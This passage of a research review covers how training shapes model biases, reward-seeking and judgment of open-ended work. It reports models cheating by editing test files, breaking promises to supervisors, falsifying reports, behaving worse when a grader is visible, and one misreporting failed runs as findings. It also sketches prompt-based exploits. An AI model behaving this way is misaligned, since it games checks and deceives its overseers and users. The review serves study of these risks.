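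This doesn't mean the pretrained models already showed strong biases. The table gives the original models' scores before and after fine-tuning. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is.

| Bias | OLMo, before → after | T5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
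| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 → −0.32 | −0.03 → 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.03 → 0.39 |

Most of the bias scores were near zero until fine-tuning. OLMo and T5 then moved in opposite directions on the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments, and most of these scores kept their direction after the researchers swapped the models' fine-tuning instructions. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. But the two models also have different architectures, which could explain some of the difference.

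If newer models behave the same way, someone could look for biases in a freely available base model and try them on commercial products built from it. However, the experiment tested fine-tuning on example answers, not reinforcement learning.

### Following a bias through one training run

The most direct way to find out how reasoning training affects a bias would be to give the same bias test to checkpoints, versions of the model saved at several points in one training run. None of these studies does that for anchoring or framing. The before-and-after tests of sycophancy and abstention described earlier come closer, but they compare stages of training and don't track a bias within a single stage.

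The closest match is the experiment on misleading hints by Soubki and colleagues, who measured the hints' influence every five updates while training their very small model. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, a trait that was never rewarded spread when it tended to occur in good answers and declined when it tended to occur in bad ones, as their equation predicts.

The equation also shows why a bias might survive training. If every answer leans towards an anchor by the same amount, favouring one answer over another can't directly reduce that bias. A bias that pretraining has spread through all of a model's answers could therefore be harder to remove than one that appears in only half of them.

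Olmo 3 would be a good model for a proper test because its developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers could ask each checkpoint newly written anchoring and framing questions, collect at least 30 answers per question, and compare the average shift and the scatter between checkpoints.

### Learning what the grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tracked reward-seeking through the training of a large reasoning model. Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model that pursues either will behave the same way. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs in which the grader rewarded something other than what the developer wanted.

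1. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership wants double ones.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used single quotation marks.

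If the first copy uses single quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the model sides with the grader by 40 percentage points. Setting two parties against each other is important because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users share it and follow it to help them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from one OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

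The researchers then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted, and a test on falsifying reports showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations, including that later checkpoints are better at learning from the documents, and concluded that none accounted for the change. But their evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

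They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems with automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one feature of coding style, the cheating version of GPT-OSS-120B shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* likewise found that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four training games without being told to.

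### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own shortcut. Each shortcut earns extra reward on only one kind of task, while the habit of working out what the grader checks could help on all 100. Spreading the same amount of training over more kinds of task gives the model less practice at each shortcut but just as much at working out what the grader checks.

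*Physics of RL* studies this idea with a simplified mathematical model. In the model, enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first, but the rarer it is, the more variety this takes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test whether variety has this effect in real training runs.

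Training on more varied problems may not make good judgment transfer to choices that cannot be checked. It rewards whatever works across all the problems, which could be careful checking or guessing what the grader wants.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate Højmark's result with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on the amount or variety of training, but Olmo 3 differs from the model Højmark studied in too many other ways to tell.

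### Can an outsider exploit a reward-seeking model?

Højmark and colleagues measured how models' behaviour changed with their beliefs about the grader, but did not test whether an outsider could profit from this. They instilled each pair of beliefs by training the model on about 20 million tokens of documents, which a supplier or customer normally can't do.

An outsider would have to change the model's beliefs through the prompt. For example, a supplier could add a line to its proposal saying that the assistant's evaluation gives full marks for choosing the fastest delivery. The published examples show that such a line could work or fail. When asked for an odd number, a late o3 checkpoint noticed a stray block of data in which a grader rewarded even numbers, and decided to follow the grader. GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict as a test and did what the user wanted. The researchers chose these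 examples by hand, so they don't show how often either response occurs.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that signs of grading can strongly affect a model's behavior. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere, refusing to help with a terrorist plot, for example. It became willing to do such things when the prompt said it would be graded and it could see a grader. If ordinary models have a weaker form of this tendency, an outsider might be able to trigger it by making a choice look like a test.

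Rewards can also encourage traits such as truthfulness and openness about uncertainty. OpenAI added a small amount of training on realistic conversations that tested these traits directly, unlike mathematics problems with an answer key. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests, including tests of sycophancy and deception. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health.

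## How well do current models judge work that has no answer key?

Experienced people still judge open-ended work better than leading models do, according to the two main 2026 studies. Both studies are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. One study varied how long the models thought, and only one model clearly judged better with more thinking time in both versions of the test.

### Scoring a judgment without an answer key

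Suppose a foundation asks a model which of two research proposals to fund. Nobody can look up the right choice, so the foundation might check whether the model agrees with experts. But experts often disagree, and a model that chooses differently because it noticed a flaw they all missed would be marked wrong.

The foundation could instead have people grade the model's written assessment against the standard they expect of a colleague. This covers more of the work, including whether the result is usable. But grading takes so long that such tests usually have few tasks, and graders may reward their own organisation's habits as well as good judgment.

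Waiting to see how projects turn out relies less on opinion, but the results can take years and depend partly on luck, and the foundation never learns how the rejected project would have gone. As a quicker substitute, *TastyBench* (2025) ranks papers by how fast they gain citations, using the slope of a straight line fitted to each paper's citations over time. Papers on fashionable topics can gain citations quickly whatever their quality, so a model could do well by predicting which topics will be fashionable.

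### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models agree with experts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

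Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with those choices 77% of the time.

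The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, about what they would get by guessing.

With 92 pairs, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points, so about 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 chose correctly in about 55 pairs. A single guesser would do at least that well about 4% of the time, but if 19 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would do so is roughly even. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers has a margin of error of about 13 points.

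Even that is optimistic, because the pairs overlap. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs that include none of those four, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%. Halving the margins of error would take four times as many pairs.

In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, the low score may be bad luck, but it could also mean that the model consistently prefers what experts dislike. That would be worse than guessing, because someone could learn the preference and write for it.

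The original results contain a preference of this kind, for proposals that closely answer the funder's question. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same question. The instructions told both the models and the researchers to ignore how well each proposal answered it, because all the proposals did so well enough. Yet 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% on these pairs when they could see the question, and Fable 5 scored 31%. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points. An applicant could exploit this preference by repeating the funder's question throughout a weak proposal, though 18 pairs are too few to say how well that would work.

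### What longer thinking changed

Raising Fable 5's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score from 48% to 60%. When it rated proposals one at a time, the choices implied by its ratings improved from 46% to 58%. Each gain is about 11 pairs, and both versions of the test used the same set of pairs, so the second gain doesn't independently confirm the first. No other model improved in both versions.

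One reason may be that the models gave the wrong weight to factors they had already identified. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel, then compared the answers with both the models' and the researchers' choices.

| Models' rating of | Correlation with their own choices | Correlation with researchers' choices |
|---|---|---|
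| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Feasibility | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models could apparently identify the newer proposal, but this had little influence on their choices. They relied heavily on their own judgments of which proposal was more important, and these barely matched the researchers' preferences. Longer thinking can produce more considerations, but it doesn't establish how much weight each should get.

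### Work graded by hand

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, which require research, writing and design as well as judgment. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 such tasks in October 2026, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The score is the share of items a model satisfies on the checklist Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

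*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have satisfied the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. That conclusion would be worthless even if every part of the write-up were clear and well organised.

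*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index seems to miss something that matters in this work. But other tests of professional work rank them differently. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Epoch also uses so few tasks that a handful of results can create much of a 17-point gap.

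On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, had trouble picking out the main findings and relied on their first attempts. Relying on first attempts could limit the value of a larger thinking budget, because a model may use the extra thinking to polish a plan it should have dropped. Epoch's summaries compare models but don't report a test of different budgets.

### Why self-preference is exploitable

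Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a company lets a model choose between the model's draft and an employee's, the model will sometimes reject the employee's draft even when it is better.

An outsider could exploit the preference if it extends to anything the same model wrote. For example, if a purchasing assistant that runs on Claude compares suppliers' bids, a supplier who knows this could have Claude write its bid and gain an advantage without lowering its price or improving its product. This would cost almost nothing, and the supplier would know in advance that the error would favor its bid. Swapping the order of the bids, which exposes position bias, wouldn't reveal the preference because the assistant would favor the same bid in either position.

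Epoch's finding doesn't show that this would work. A model might favour a draft only because it wrote it earlier in the same task, in which case a fresh copy would judge fairly. Or it might judge the draft by the same mistaken standards it used to write it, in which case every copy would share the error. Researchers could test these explanations by having a fresh copy and a model from another developer judge unlabelled human and model drafts. *TASTE* can't distinguish between the two explanations because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair.

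A buyer could have one model rewrite all the bids in the same style before another judges them. That would hide each author's style, but wouldn't help if the judge misses the same flaws the author missed.

### Other explanations for the low scores

Prompting affects the results. In the main version of *TASTE*, models read the researchers' grading guide and predicted how a particular researcher would choose. The table shows the percentage of correct choices in that version and three others.

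| Model | No guide | Guide (main version) | Guide and examples | Guide, model's own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 59 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 66 | 60 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 53 | 55 |
| Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 41 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 54 | 47 |

Opus 5 scored from 41% to 62% depending on the prompt, so its near-chance result in the main version is weak evidence about its judgment. Still, no model reached the researchers' 77% with any of these prompts. Picking the best prompt for each model after seeing the results would also exaggerate the model's ability.

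Label errors explain less. Suppose each researcher independently picks the better proposal with probability r. Two researchers then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is 0.77 when r is about 0.87. A perfect judge would therefore match only about 87% of the labels, and a model that matched 60% would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time. Consistent with this estimate, Fable 5 scored 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' comparisons supported the label.

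A harder problem is that the labels may reflect the researchers' shared taste, in which case a model with good but different priorities would do badly. The researchers came from two AI safety organisations, and one of them supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

The models may also have lacked information. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The grading guide penalised already published ideas, which are hard to identify without a search. But missing information can't explain why models improved when Baig and colleagues hid the question. It is also a weaker explanation on Epoch's tasks, where models had tools and finding the relevant context was part of the task.

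### Is the gap with checkable work growing?

The same generation of models is far stronger on work that can be checked. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

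*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The *TASTE* results are consistent with this, since newer models haven't done better. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, five points more than Opus 5, released nine months later. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* likewise describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and very good at producing what an AI grader will like, but poor at working out what the user wanted.

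Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is because their designers favour tasks that a program can mark. Naam also finds a widening gap between forecasts and the length of tasks that AI completes inside companies. Much of that work is programming, so the gap could widen even if models' judgment kept pace with their other abilities.

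Epoch's results provide the best evidence that the gap may be closing, at least for one developer. Anthropic's leading model rose from 65% in October to about 82% in November, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. The comparison assumes that the tasks and checklists were equally hard in both rounds. Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

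In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. When asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick says its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. But this is one user's impression of a few impressive projects, and only later outcomes can test a judgment about whether the business would make money.

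Training that rewards good open-ended answers improves those answers more than training on mathematics does, as the previous section described. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what developers have chosen to reward, which is also a reason to expect progress.

Test scores alone can't show whether the gap between mathematics and open-ended work is growing. A model that scores 98% on a mathematics test can barely raise its score, so any progress on open-ended work will make the gap look smaller, even if the model's mathematical ability is growing faster. A harder mathematics test could make the gap look large again without any change in the model's judgment.
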